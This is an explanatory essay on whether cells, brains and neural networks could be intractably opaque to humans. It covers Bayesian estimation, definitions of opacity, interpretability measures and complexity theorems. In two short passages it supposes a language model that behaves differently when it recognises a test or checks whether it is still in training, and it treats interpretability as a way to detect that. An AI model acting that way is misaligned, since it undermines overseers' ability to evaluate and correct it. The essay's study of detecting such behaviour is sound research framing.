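# Whether complex systems can be permanently opaque to humans, and how to estimate the chance

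## The dispute over opaque systems, and the ideas needed to follow it

Some systems do useful work although nobody can fully explain how they do it. Living cells and brains are long-standing examples, and the neural networks behind modern artificial intelligence are a recent one. Researchers disagree about whether the missing explanations will ever be found. A system is *intractably opaque* if humans could not come to understand it, to a stated standard, with any realistic amount of effort. Nobody can wait forever to find out whether a given system is intractably opaque, so anyone who has to act on the question, for instance in deciding whether to fund research into how neural networks work internally, needs to estimate the probability that it is.

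One version of the dispute starts with an anecdote in *Book Review* (2019), AI researcher John Wentworth's essay on a biology textbook. Wentworth recalled a talk by a synthetic biologist (someone who engineers living cells). The biologist had evolved an electronic circuit with a genetic algorithm, a program that repeatedly makes random changes to a set of candidate designs and keeps the ones that perform best. The biologist took a printout to a colleague in electrical engineering and asked what the circuit did. The engineer refused to analyse it "because it was not designed to be understandable by humans."

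The biologist saw this as the root problem of biology. Organisms come from random mutations, which connect parts without any plan. Biologists can take an organism apart or simulate the whole, but on this view they have no reason to expect a deeper understanding. Wentworth names neither the biologist nor the circuit, so the story is better read as an illustration than as evidence, although documented experiments with evolved circuits do exist.

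Drew Endy, a bioengineer then at MIT, came to a related view through failed predictions. Endy (2008), in *Engineering Biology*, described using computer models of a virus to choose changes that ought to make it grow faster. When Endy made the changes in the laboratory, the virus grew more slowly. Endy concluded that evolution does not select for designs that people can understand, and turned to building biological systems from scratch. That conclusion is hard to dispute, but it is weaker than the engineer's refusal, because a system can be understandable even if nothing selected it for being so. A few short laws describe the solar system's orbits very well, for example.

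Wentworth had once shared the biologist's view and had applied it to deep neural networks too. A major reason Wentworth gave it up was the textbook under review, Uri Alon's *An Introduction to Systems Biology*, in which Alon argues that the networks controlling genes in cells reuse a small set of circuit patterns whose functions people can work out. Wentworth added that a system people do not understand looks like random noise to them whether or not it has structure, so the tangle on the engineer's printout was poor evidence for or against structure.

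### Why neural networks raise the same question

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values. It consists of layers of units called neurons, each of which computes one number from its inputs. The adjustable values, called weights, determine how much each input counts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of a network that processes images. Its first layers may detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers combine these into more complex patterns such as faces.

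Developers write a training procedure, usually a form of stochastic gradient descent, that sets the weights automatically. The procedure runs the network on a batch of examples, measures the error in its outputs, shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats with another batch. For a language model, the error in the first stage of training measures how badly the network predicts the next piece of a text. After enough repetitions, the network can translate or write code, although nobody has written instructions for either.

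The developers are then in much the same position as everyone else. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) says that developers need only design the training process, and that in almost all cases they do not understand the mechanisms it produces. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, acknowledges this in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), writing that the strategies a model learns in training arrive "inscrutable to us, the model's developers."

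People in the field often remark that training resembles evolution. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported that the researcher Naomi Saphra likes to adapt the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky's line that nothing in biology makes sense except in the light of evolution. In her version, nothing in AI makes sense except in the light of stochastic gradient descent. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, writing that evolution and training are both simple in principle but produce very intricate mechanisms.

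A biologist cannot read the state of every molecule in a living cell, but anyone with a copy of a neural network can read every weight and every neuron's output, change any of them, and run the network again. The network is still hard to understand because there are so many of these values and they have no obvious order. A modern system has millions of neurons and trillions of connections, according to *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten.

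*Mechanistic interpretability* is research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by its internal computations. Sharkey and colleagues describe its main method as reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test them.

An experiment by Lindsey and colleagues is an example of a test. They gave the model Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly answered "Austin". They found a group of components in the model that appeared to represent Texas. When they suppressed that group and activated components for California, which they had identified from a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model had reached its original answer partly by identifying Texas, and had not simply memorised the sentence.

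These successes are partial. The same researchers reported satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and said that even in those cases they had captured only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Sceptics can read this as a sign of opacity, or optimists as early progress. The argument was still going on in October 2026, when Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* presented two opposing views. Nick Cammarata, of the startup Goodfire, claimed that bad tools and a failure of imagination largely explain the apparent opacity. Neel Nanda, of Google DeepMind, doubted that anyone could guarantee a complete picture.

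### The textbook objection, and what a prior is

In the comments under Wentworth's review, a reader objected that a textbook is a biased sample because its author can include only mechanisms that somebody has understood. This is a *selection effect*, a distortion that arises when some cases are more likely than others to be recorded. Biological mechanisms might vary greatly in how opaque they are, and Alon might have drawn his examples from those that are easier to understand. As an example of a hard one, the reader suggested whatever in the mathematician John von Neumann's brain allowed him to found the field of cellular automata (grids of cells that change state by simple rules).

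Another reader thought the same bias applies within a single organism. A map of a bacterium's gene network shows only the connections that biologists have detected. Loops and complicated connections are harder to detect, so the map may look simpler than the actual network.

Wentworth accepted that the objection was natural, but replied that until biologists have solved all of biology, there will be mechanisms they do not understand, and that such gaps do not show that the mechanisms are opaque. How much to infer from these gaps depends on the *prior*, the probability given to a claim before considering the evidence at hand.

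Bayes' rule states how a prior and a piece of evidence combine. It is simplest in terms of odds, which compare the probability that a claim is true with the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 1 to 4. The strength of the evidence is its *likelihood ratio*: how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The rule is then a single multiplication:

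posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

The posterior odds are the odds after taking the evidence into account. Suppose, in an example from the University of Dundee, that 2% of athletes are doping, so the prior odds for any one of them are 1 to 49. An athlete tests positive, and a positive result is 19 times as likely for someone who is doping as for someone who is not. Multiplying the prior odds by 19 gives posterior odds of 19 to 49, which is a probability of 19/68, or about 28%, so the athlete is probably innocent even though the test is strong evidence of doping.

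Counting the athletes gives the same answer. Among 10,000 athletes, 200 are doping. If the test catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,800, the ratio of the two rates is 19, and the test produces 190 correct positives and 490 false ones. The false positives outnumber the correct ones because far more of the athletes are innocent.

The rule also makes Wentworth's remark about noise more exact. If a system that people have not yet understood looks messy whether or not they could ever understand it, then its messy appearance has a likelihood ratio close to 1 and barely changes the odds.

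### Wentworth's three arguments

Wentworth began a fuller reply to the first reader by conceding that opaque systems exist. It is easy to find possible programs that humans could not make sense of, and cryptography and computational complexity theory (the study of how much computing a problem requires) give this claim some theoretical support. Wentworth's example was the pseudorandom number generator, a program that follows fixed rules but whose output looks random. The prior for opacity therefore cannot be zero. The concession is limited, however, because evolution and training select programs that work rather than picking at random from all possible programs.

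Another reader thought the issue was trivial, since a clever person could understand almost any mechanism with enough effort. Wentworth disagreed because he had heard people sincerely argue the opposite, and had once done so himself. The shortest program that reproduces an organism's behaviour might be too long to fit in a human brain. People could perhaps print it as a very long book, but it would look like thousands of pages of random noise, because it would have no patterns left that could be used to shorten it. The claim that biology is understandable could therefore have turned out to be false.

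The next argument is that people can know a system is not opaque, by coming to understand it, but can never be as sure that a system is opaque. Under Bayes' rule, a single success rules out intractable opacity, because researchers would have no chance of understanding an intractably opaque system, which makes the likelihood ratio zero. A failure raises the odds that the system is opaque, because failure is certain if it is opaque and less than certain if it is not. But as long as the attempt could also have failed on a system that humans could understand, the likelihood ratio is finite and the odds never reach certainty. Wentworth said that how much a failure raises the odds depends on who tried, how much effort they put in and what incentives they had.

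Finally, Wentworth cited personal experience. Wentworth had argued that many systems, in several fields besides biology, were in some way intractably opaque to humans, and had later turned out to be wrong in most cases. This record gave Wentworth "a pretty significant prior against opacity", though how much weight it deserves is open to question.

Overall, Wentworth held that Alon's book supports a generally low prior on opacity, and that the main evidence about any particular system is whether people have tried to understand it and failed. This only partly answers the first reader, who was asking what share of the remaining mechanisms people will be able to understand. The book's examples, though a biased sample, are enough to refute the biologist in the anecdote, who saw no reason to expect any deeper understanding of organisms, but they provide little evidence about that share.

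### Outside view and inside view

Wentworth regretted that all of these were "outside-view arguments". An *outside view* is an estimate based on how similar cases turned out, and an *inside view* is an estimate based on the workings of the particular case. Someone planning to renovate a kitchen takes an inside view if they add up the days that the plumbing, wiring and cabinets should take, and an outside view if they ask how long other people's kitchens took. An outside view needs a *reference class*, the set of past cases used for the estimate, and the estimate may change depending on whether that class is, say, all kitchens or only those in old houses.

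Wentworth's arguments rest on what exists among all possible programs, on who has tried to understand a system, and on whether earlier claims of opacity turned out to be right. Because they don't depend on how any particular cell or network works, they would apply equally to a bacterium, a brain or a language model, and they give no reason to think one of these is more likely to be opaque than another.

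Wentworth thought an inside view was possible. Systems that people have come to understand, such as biological circuits, seemed visibly different from systems that there is some theoretical reason to call opaque, such as pseudorandom number generators. If researchers could state that difference precisely, they might be able to examine a neural network and determine which group it resembles. In 2019 Wentworth knew of no useful way to formalise the idea, and expected that finding one would require solving a large part of the open problems in embedded agency, the theory of agents that are part of the world they reason about.

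## Stating what "opaque" means before giving a probability

Two people who give different probabilities that a system is intractably opaque may still agree about the system. The definition mentions humans, a stated standard and a realistic amount of effort, and each person may have interpreted these differently. Before giving a probability, they have to settle who is trying to understand the system, at what level of description, how accurate that understanding must be, and how much effort can go into it.

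Whether a company's payroll program counts as opaque depends on these choices. The staff who run it may not know how it calculates a tax deduction, while the programmers who wrote it can explain the rule in a minute. Those programmers could not describe what every transistor does during the calculation. They might be able to explain 99 out of 100 payslips in a day but need a month for the last one.

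### Humphreys's definitions

Many later writers start from two definitions in the philosopher Paul Humphreys's *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (2009). The paper discusses computer simulations, in which a computer works out how a model of something, such as the atmosphere, changes over time. A process is *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its "epistemically relevant elements", which are roughly the parts that matter for deciding whether to accept the result. A process is *essentially opaque* to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible for them to know all of those elements.

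Ordinary opacity is common and often temporary. If a student misses a step in a proof on Monday and works it out on Tuesday, the proof was opaque to the student only on Monday. Essential opacity depends on what kind of knower the person is, so it isn't tied to a particular time. Humphreys thought that most processes in computational science are essentially opaque, since the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice.

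Both definitions use the word "all", so one unknown element is enough to make a process opaque. Someone could therefore know 99% of the relevant elements of a process that has essential opacity. If the standard is anything less than complete knowledge, such a process might not be intractably opaque.

Humphreys left open which elements are relevant, saying that this depends on the kind of process. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, argued that this gap is a problem. People can divide a simulation into large steps, such as working out the state of the atmosphere at a certain hour, or into tiny ones, such as adding two numbers. The large steps are clearly relevant, and there are few enough that a scientist can know their results. No one can know all the tiny steps because there are too many, but it is doubtful that each one is relevant.

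The choice of level can also decide whether complete knowledge is useful. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg on a computer that tracks every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce so much data that nobody could recognise the turbulence or the temperature in it. Physicists can measure and explain the temperature without tracking individual molecules.

### Degrees of opacity

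San Pedro argued in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity* (2024) that both of Humphreys's kinds of opacity come in degrees. A process can be more opaque to one person than to another, or more opaque to someone now than after a year of study. If a process is essentially opaque to someone, they can't reduce its opacity below some minimum, but they may be able to reduce it a lot before reaching that minimum.

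People can also reduce opacity by replacing a process with a simpler one. San Pedro's example is a pendulum of length L, whose angle θ obeys the equation

d²θ/dt² + (g/L) sin θ = 0

where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This equation has no solution in elementary functions, so San Pedro treats it as a job for a computer, which approximates the motion in a large number of small steps. For small swings, however, sin θ is almost equal to θ. Putting θ in its place gives an equation with a short exact solution:

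θ(t) = θ₀ cos(√(g/L) · t)

where θ₀ is the starting angle. Anyone who knows some calculus can follow the whole derivation, so the opacity has gone.

San Pedro considers the objection that the opacity has only moved into the expert knowledge that justifies the approximation. The objection is weak here, because mathematicians can calculate the approximation's error. A pendulum that swings 10 degrees to either side takes about 0.2% longer per swing than the formula gives, and one that swings 90 degrees takes about 18% longer. Someone who accepts errors of up to 1% can therefore use the formula to understand small swings but not large ones.

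Humphreys also accepted that new mathematics could have this effect. He wrote that the opacity of the relation between a model and its application would disappear if exact solutions became available. This is hard to reconcile with calling the opacity essential, since human nature would not have changed.

### Whether the limits lie in the knower

Humphreys's definitions always make opacity depend on the knower. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, disagreed, arguing that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither comes from the knower's limits nor changes with them. That opacity would be the same whether the knower was one person, a whole field or people working with AI.

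A calculation by Symons and Horner (2016), in *Software Error as a Limit to Inquiry for Finite Agents*, supports this kind of claim. They considered a program of 1,000 lines with one either-or branch in every ten lines, which gives 100 branches and 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, possible paths. Testing every path at one per second would take about 10¹³ lifetimes of the universe. An automatic tester limited only by the time light takes to travel one metre would still need about 10,000 lifetimes. They argue that testing a sample of paths is not enough, because nobody can be sure that the errors follow a pattern that a sample would reveal. They concluded that no finite knower, human or otherwise, can in general establish how errors are distributed in any but the smallest programs.

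This limits testing, but people can often understand a program without testing every path. A program that asks 100 yes-or-no questions and adds a point for each "yes" also has 2¹⁰⁰ paths, but anyone who reads it can see what it will do on every one.

*Epistemic Opacity, Confirmation Holism and Technical Debt* (Newman, 2015) made a similar point about simulations. Newman argued that well-designed software is not opaque, because its developers have divided it into manageable parts, so nobody needs to follow every path through it. Simulations become opaque when programmers patch code together to get it working and leave their successors to build on it. Newman cited a study of many releases of a large software system. Faults that spanned several components took more than 20 times as many changes to fix as faults within one component, and were six to eight times more likely to survive from one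 release to the next.

These figures come from a single system, but they are good evidence that tangled design makes software harder to repair. They do not show that good design is enough to make a simulation understandable. Beisbart's counterexample is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by a few simple rules. Its program is very clear, but people still find it very difficult to understand how its patterns arise. Newman's remedy is also harder to apply to neural networks, because nobody designs their mechanisms.

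The time available also matters. Schliesser (2026), in *On Humphreys opacity, Reverse Engineering, and Social Externalities of LLMs*, defines a process as opaque if the person responsible for a decision cannot survey the process's steps in time. By this definition, a language model might be opaque to a doctor who has one minute but transparent to a research team that has ten years. Schliesser sets aside whether the cause is physical or just a matter of cost. Anyone estimating the chance of intractable opacity has to consider this, because cheaper methods could solve a cost problem but not remove a physical limit.

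### Understanding, prediction and control

Someone might know every step of a process and still not understand it. Beisbart imagines a super-scientist, Susan, who has checked every computation in a simulation. She knows that a variable rose above 1 at a certain step, and she knows all the values at the step before. But she may not grasp that those earlier values are the reason for the rise, or be able to tell what would have happened if one of them had been different.

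Beisbart therefore defines opacity as a disposition to resist knowledge and understanding. A method is opaque to the extent that average scientists who have set it up and run it for the first time find it difficult to know and understand why it produces its results. For example, the climate model HadCM3 projected that average sea level would rise 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists can know why in a limited sense, because they know the model's starting state and equations and have good reason to think that the program solves the equations correctly. To understand the result, they would also have to work out how it would change if the model treated clouds differently, or what would bring it down to 0.32 metres. They can run the model again to find out, but each run takes a lot of computing time, which Beisbart counts as part of the difficulty.

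This definition measures difficulty rather than impossibility, so a system can be very opaque now without being intractably opaque. Beisbart leaves open what opacity would mean for a person and a machine working together.

Understanding is also separate from prediction and control, and people can have any one without the other two. Geologists understand why earthquakes happen along a fault, but they cannot predict the day of the next one or prevent it. Babylonian astronomers predicted lunar eclipses from a cycle of about 18 years, but they could not explain eclipses physically or influence them. A dog owner can keep a dog off the road with a short leash without understanding why it pulls or predicting which way it will pull next.

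A prediction must also be finished before the event it predicts. As Humphreys pointed out, a weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, however good its equations were.

People can easily predict and control a neural network in some ways without understanding its mechanisms. Anyone who has a copy can find out what the network will do with a given input by running the copy first, and developers can change its behaviour by training it further. Being able to do these things is therefore not much evidence that people could understand the mechanisms. Even if a network turned out to be intractably opaque, people might still be able to control it.

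### Measuring how much people understand

These definitions do not say how to measure the share of a system that people understand. In an online discussion, an interpretability researcher sketched a measure that they admitted was half-baked. Someone would write a manual that people can understand, then check how much of the network's performance it explains. The shorter the manual needed for a given level of performance, the simpler the network is for humans.

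The researcher's example was an imaginary model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable values) and a loss of 2 nats. Loss is the prediction error that training reduces. The model gives a probability to every piece of text that might come next. If it gave probability p to the piece that came next, its loss on that piece is −ln p, measured in nats because ln is the natural logarithm. Its overall loss is the average over many pieces. Perfect prediction would give a loss of 0, and a loss of 2 nats corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻², or about 13.5%, for the correct piece.

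Suppose a 300-kilobyte manual explains how the model could reach a loss of 2.5 nats. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of e⁻²·⁵, or about 8.2%, for the correct piece, and the full model gives that piece about 1.65 times as much probability. But the manual would be about 50,000 words, the length of a short novel, while 100 billion parameters at two bytes each fill 200 gigabytes, nearly 700,000 times as much space.

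The share of the model's performance that the manual recovers depends on the baseline. Spreading the probability evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8 nats. The model improves on this by 8.8 nats and the manual by 8.3, which is 94% as much. But if the baseline is a much smaller network with a loss of 3 nats, the model improves on it by 1 nat and the manual by 0.5, which is 50% as much. A standard based on this measure therefore needs a stated baseline.

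A manual can also have a good average loss and still miss rare behaviour. If it does worse than the model by 10 nats on one piece of text in a million, its average loss rises by only 0.00001 nats, even if that text is the only one on which the model does something dangerous.

A manual may also predict a system's outputs correctly without describing how the system produces them. A manual with a table matching cities to state capitals would give "Austin" for the sentence about Dallas, but Claude 3.5 Haiku reached that answer partly by identifying Texas. A *faithful explanation* matches how the system actually works, on all inputs or on a stated share of them, and the table does not. Only experiments on the network's internal parts, like the one on Texas, can reveal the difference. Failing to find a short manual also doesn't show that none exists, and theorems limit what anyone can prove about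 the shortest one.

### Three claims about one language model

Consider a single large language model, and suppose that a whole research field spends 20 years trying to understand it. The researchers may use AI to find explanations, but people have to be able to follow the results. Here are three claims about what they could achieve, from the most demanding to the least:

- A complete account: they could faithfully explain everything the model does, on every input, leaving none of its performance unexplained.
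- An account of most mechanisms: they could give a faithful explanation that recovers 90% of the model's improvement over a named smaller network, on ordinary text.
- An answer to one named question: they could find out, for example, whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test, using a method that gives the right answer for at least 95% of models where the answer is already known.

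The model is intractably opaque by a given standard if the claim for that standard is false, so each claim needs its own probability. A complete account would include most mechanisms and answer the named question, so it cannot be more likely than either of those. An account of most mechanisms might not answer the question, because the relevant mechanism could be among those nobody has explained.

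Humphreys's essential opacity rules out only a complete account, because it means that people cannot know *all* the relevant elements. Neel Nanda likewise doubts that anyone could guarantee a complete picture, but someone could share that doubt and still expect researchers to explain most of the mechanisms. A successful explanation rules out intractable opacity only for the standard of explanation it meets. The Texas experiment, for example, answered only one question about one model.

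## What proofs of opacity establish

Several published theorems look as if they might settle one of the three claims about the language model, which would make it unnecessary to estimate that claim's probability. Some show that most objects have no short description, and others show that a short explanation of a complex model must be wrong somewhere. Each theorem depends on assumptions about the system, the explanation or the method of search, and those assumptions determine which of the claims it affects.

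### Most possible objects have no short description

The simplest argument only requires counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of n bits (0s and 1s). Suppose someone wants to shorten one of them by at least 20 bits, by finding a program of at most n − 20 bits that prints it. The number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻²⁰ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁹ − 1

Each program prints at most one string, so fewer than one string in 524,288 (2¹⁹) has a program that short. The length of the shortest program that produces an object is the object's *Kolmogorov complexity*. Switching programming languages changes it by at most a fixed number of bits. Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, applies the same count to explanations. At most 2ᵏ⁺¹ − 1 functions have a program of k bits or fewer, so short explanations can cover only a tiny share of all possible functions.

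This supports Wentworth's concession that many possible programs would make no sense to humans. Like that concession, it applies only weakly to evolved and trained systems, because they are not random picks from all possible programs.

A short description of a system also doesn't guarantee that people can understand it. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, given only the rules. Its training code and the random numbers it started from would fit in a small file, and running that file on identical hardware could in principle recreate the network's tens of millions of weights. The file would describe the network completely without explaining how the network chooses a move.

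Counting cannot show that any particular system lacks a short description, either. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin proved in the 1970s that such proofs are impossible beyond a certain description length. A program could search through every proof in standard mathematics until it finds one showing that some string has a complexity of more than a million bits, and then print that string. The program itself might need 50,000 bits. If it succeeded, a 50,000-bit program would have printed a string that no program under a million bits can print. So, provided standard mathematics proves only true statements, no such proof exists.

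By the same reasoning, even if no manual shorter than a gigabyte could describe a certain network's behaviour exactly, nobody could prove it.

### Opacity by design

Wentworth's example of an opaque program is a pseudorandom generator, which turns a short random string, called the seed, into a much longer one. The generator is secure if no efficient test can distinguish its output from a truly random string. A test is efficient if its running time is at most some fixed power of the seed's length. Any such test must classify the generator's output as random with almost the same probability as a truly random string, and as seeds get longer, the difference must shrink faster than the inverse of any fixed power of their length.

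A generator might turn a 256-bit seed into a million bits. That output has low Kolmogorov complexity, because the program and the seed together are a short description of it. But finding that description is hard, because there are about 10⁷⁷ possible seeds and, if the generator is secure, nobody can do much better than trying them one at a time.

The generator's program, however, may fit on a page, and its designers understand every line. Only its output is opaque, and only to people who do not have the seed. Researchers studying a neural network have all of its weights, so they do not face the problem of guessing a seed. A network could still contain a scrambled computation, but cryptographers scramble things on purpose, and there is no obvious reason ordinary training would do the same.

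Nobody has proved that any generator is secure in this sense. Anyone can check a guessed seed quickly by running the generator and comparing the outputs. If P = NP, meaning that every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve, there is a fast way to find the seed. A proof that a generator is secure would therefore prove P ≠ NP, which is still unproven.

Even for cryptography, the standard example of deliberate opacity, confidence comes largely from failed attacks and so rests partly on an outside view. That confidence can be misplaced. In December 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic announced that researchers testing unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

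### Short explanations must be wrong somewhere

Rao treats an AI system as a function f, which gives an output for every input, and an explanation as a function g that approximates it and is simple enough for people to follow. The Complexity Gap Theorem compares their Kolmogorov complexities, K(f) and K(g):

if K(g) < K(f) − c, then g(x) ≠ f(x) for at least one input x

Here c is a constant that depends only on the programming language. If g matched f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so K(f) could be no larger than K(g), which contradicts the assumption.

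The theorem does not show that any real system is complex. K(f) is the length of the shortest program that behaves like the network, and that program may be far shorter than the file that stores the network's weights. An exact explanation could therefore be much smaller than the network. The theorem also guarantees only that an explanation shorter than K(f) gives a wrong answer on at least one input.

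Suppose a system answers yes or no to each of the roughly one billion 30-bit inputs. It follows a one-line rule except on 1,000 inputs chosen at random. An exact explanation has to identify those exceptions, which will almost certainly take about 21,000 bits. The rule alone might take 200 bits, and it gives the right answer for 99.9999% of inputs.

Whether the rule is good enough depends on how one measures error. Rao distinguishes the average error from the worst-case error, which is the largest error on any single input. The one-line rule has a tiny average error, but its worst-case error is as large as possible, because answering "yes" instead of "no" is the biggest mistake the system allows. Like a manual with a good average loss, the rule could still be wrong on the few inputs where the system does something dangerous.

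Tolerating errors helps much less when a function has no pattern. Rao considers a function that gives a random yes or no to each input. The proof shows that any explanation up to about 18% as long as the full table of answers will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of inputs, so a random function has no explanation that is both short and fairly accurate. Rao claims the same error rate for any explanation even slightly shorter than the table, which is too strong. An explanation could list the answers for 60% of the inputs and give "yes" for the rest. It would be wrong on about half of the remaining 40%, or 20% of the total.

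Rao describes a simple kind of explanation for functions whose output changes gradually. It divides the possible inputs into small cells and records one output for each. Suppose every input variable lies between 0 and 1, and the outputs at any two points differ by no more than the distance between the points. With one variable, 50 cells keep the error within 0.01. The same accuracy requires about 5,000 cells with two variables and about 10²² with ten.

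Rao suggests that this growth is part of why AI systems with many inputs are so hard to explain. But the calculation shows only that a table of that size is sufficient. A function that averages its ten inputs also changes gradually, and one line explains it exactly. Rao gives a lower bound to show that the growth is unavoidable, but the averaging function is a counterexample to the bound as stated.

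In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) proved a related theorem that takes the AI's performance into account. They showed that four things cannot all be true: the task is complex, the AI does it well, the explanation is completely faithful, and the explanation is interpretable. They use shortness as a stand-in for interpretability because people can read and remember only a limited amount. They call an explanation completely faithful if a fixed program can use it to calculate the probability of every possible output to any desired precision.

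Suppose that the model receives a prompt x and that the right answer is y. Anyone with a completely faithful explanation can calculate the probability Q that the model gives to y. A standard coding method can then represent y in about −log₂ Q bits, so that likelier answers have shorter codes. The explanation and the code together are enough to reconstruct y from x, so they cannot be shorter than the shortest program that does this. If C(y|x) is the length of that program, then, apart from small terms,

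explanation length + (−log₂ Q) ≥ C(y|x)

A good model gives the right answer a high probability, which makes the code for that answer short. If C(y|x) is large, the explanation has to supply the rest of the information needed to get y from x.

The inequality never requires an explanation much longer than the answer. A program can always produce an answer by containing it, so C(y|x) is never much larger than the answer. If the shortest program for a typical answer is 10,000 bits long and the code is 4,000 bits long, the explanation must have at least 6,000 bits, which is 750 characters, or about a paragraph. For a chatbot that writes answers of a page or two, the inequality does not rule out a faithful manual the length of a short novel.

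Suzuki and Wang point out that one can count the network's internal values as part of its output. This could greatly raise the minimum length of an explanation, but the explanation would then have to reproduce all those values.

They also call the complexity of real tasks a hypothesis. To support it, they note that no program generated text well enough before large language models. They leave partly faithful explanations to future work, and recommend explaining only the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

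If a language model's behaviour is complex, Rao's theorem rules out a short, complete account of it. Neither theorem bears on whether researchers could recover 90% of the model's improvement over a smaller network, or answer one specific question.

### Hard searches and typical cases

A short explanation might exist and still be too hard to find. In mechanistic interpretability, a *circuit* is a part of a network that carries out a particular task. A network of 1,000 neurons has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible subsets of neurons, so nobody can test them all. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* (2025), Federico Adolfi, Martina Vilas and Todd Wareham studied whether a faster method could always succeed in a reasonable time. They proved that many versions of the search are intractable even for a simple type of network, including some that accept approximate answers.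 Some less demanding versions are tractable.

Proofs like these often show that a problem is *NP-hard*, which means a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. To prove this for circuits, a researcher shows how to convert any puzzle of a kind already known to be hard into a network, so that finding the network's smallest circuit solves the puzzle. If P ≠ NP, no method can quickly find the smallest circuit in every network.

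This is *worst-case hardness*, which means that every method is slow on some networks. Those could be networks that somebody built out of puzzles, and training might rarely or never produce anything like them.

Chip designers rely on a similar gap. They check designs by asking whether any setting of many yes-or-no variables satisfies a list of conditions. This problem is NP-hard, but software routinely solves cases with many thousands of variables because real designs have regularities it can exploit.

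Typical cases can also be hard. A cipher would be useless if only a few keys were difficult to break, so cryptographers need problems that are hard for almost every key. Proving that circuits are usually hard to find would require a precise mathematical description of the networks that training tends to produce, and nobody has one yet.

Small changes to the question can also remove the difficulty. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) studied *sufficient reasons*, sets of input features that guarantee a model's prediction or make it likely. For example, an applicant's income and debts might be enough to make a model refuse a loan, whatever else is on the form. The task is to find a set with no unnecessary features.

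For a single prediction by a neural network, this task is NP-hard. But if the set only has to work on average over a dataset, Bassan and colleagues proved that a simple method solves the problem in polynomial time. It starts with all the features and removes them one at a time, stopping when any further removal would take the average below the target. This works because holding one more feature fixed never lowers the average. But holding one more fixed can lower the probability of a single prediction, so in that case the method may stop before it has removed every unnecessary feature.

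The explanation problem for single predictions is NP-hard even when the model is a decision tree, which is a flow chart of simple questions. People can easily read a small decision tree, so the hardness of an explanation problem is weak evidence that a model is opaque. A solution to the easier problem identifies which inputs matter but does not explain how the network uses them.

### Computational irreducibility

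A process is *computationally irreducible* if nobody can find its outcome faster than by running it. The physicist Stephen Wolfram has suggested that such processes are common in nature, and that this is why scientists struggle to understand complex systems. Wiles's *Kolmogorov Complexity vs. Computational Irreducibility* explains how irreducibility differs from having no short description. A process that follows a one-line rule may still have no shortcut to its millionth step.

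The online essay *The limited upside of interpretability* applies this idea to AI, arguing that a highly capable AI interacting with its environment will plausibly be irreducible. The most efficient way to predict its behaviour would then be to run it in that exact environment, and studying its circuits would be no faster.

The main support for this is an analogy with ecosystems. The essay quotes ecologists who think ecosystems are irreducible, partly because their communities are complex and new niches can appear. The author expects similar features in advanced AI. The analogy makes irreducibility plausible but does not prove it. The same ecologists write that people can often explain an ecosystem's behaviour in hindsight, even when they could not have predicted it. An irreducible system may therefore still be understandable.

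The author accepts that *coarse-grained* models, which leave out fine detail, can make reliable predictions about irreducible systems, but expects these predictions to be limited in scope. A commenter replied that limited predictions may be the important ones. Nobody can predict AlphaZero's exact moves without running it, but someone who knows roughly how it works can predict that it will win. Similarly, researchers might find that an AI is checking whether it is still in training, even if they can't predict everything it will do.

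Israeli and Goldenfeld, in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, had already tested whether coarse descriptions can get around irreducibility. They used the simplest cellular automata, which consist of a row of black and white cells. At each step, a cell's new colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can be coloured in eight ways, and a rule assigns a new colour for each, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules. Wolfram had run many of these automata and conjectured that most of the complicated ones were irreducible.

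Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped the cells into blocks of N and used a fixed mapping to replace each block with one coarse cell. They then looked for a new rule to govern the coarse cells. For every possible starting row, running the original rule for N steps and then applying the mapping had to give exactly the same row as applying the mapping first and then running the new rule for one step.

Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld divided its cells into blocks of three and made a coarse cell black only if all three cells were black. The coarse cells then follow rule 128, under which a cell stays black only if it and both its neighbours are black, so black regions shrink by one coarse cell at each end per step. Each step of rule 128 covers three steps of rule 146. If ten neighbouring blocks are completely black and the blocks on either side are not,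 none of the ten will still be completely black after 15 steps of rule 146. Anyone can work this out without running the automaton, although they cannot predict the smaller patterns around those blocks.

They found coarse versions of 240 of the 256 rules. They did not know whether the other 16 had no coarse versions or their computers were too slow to find them.

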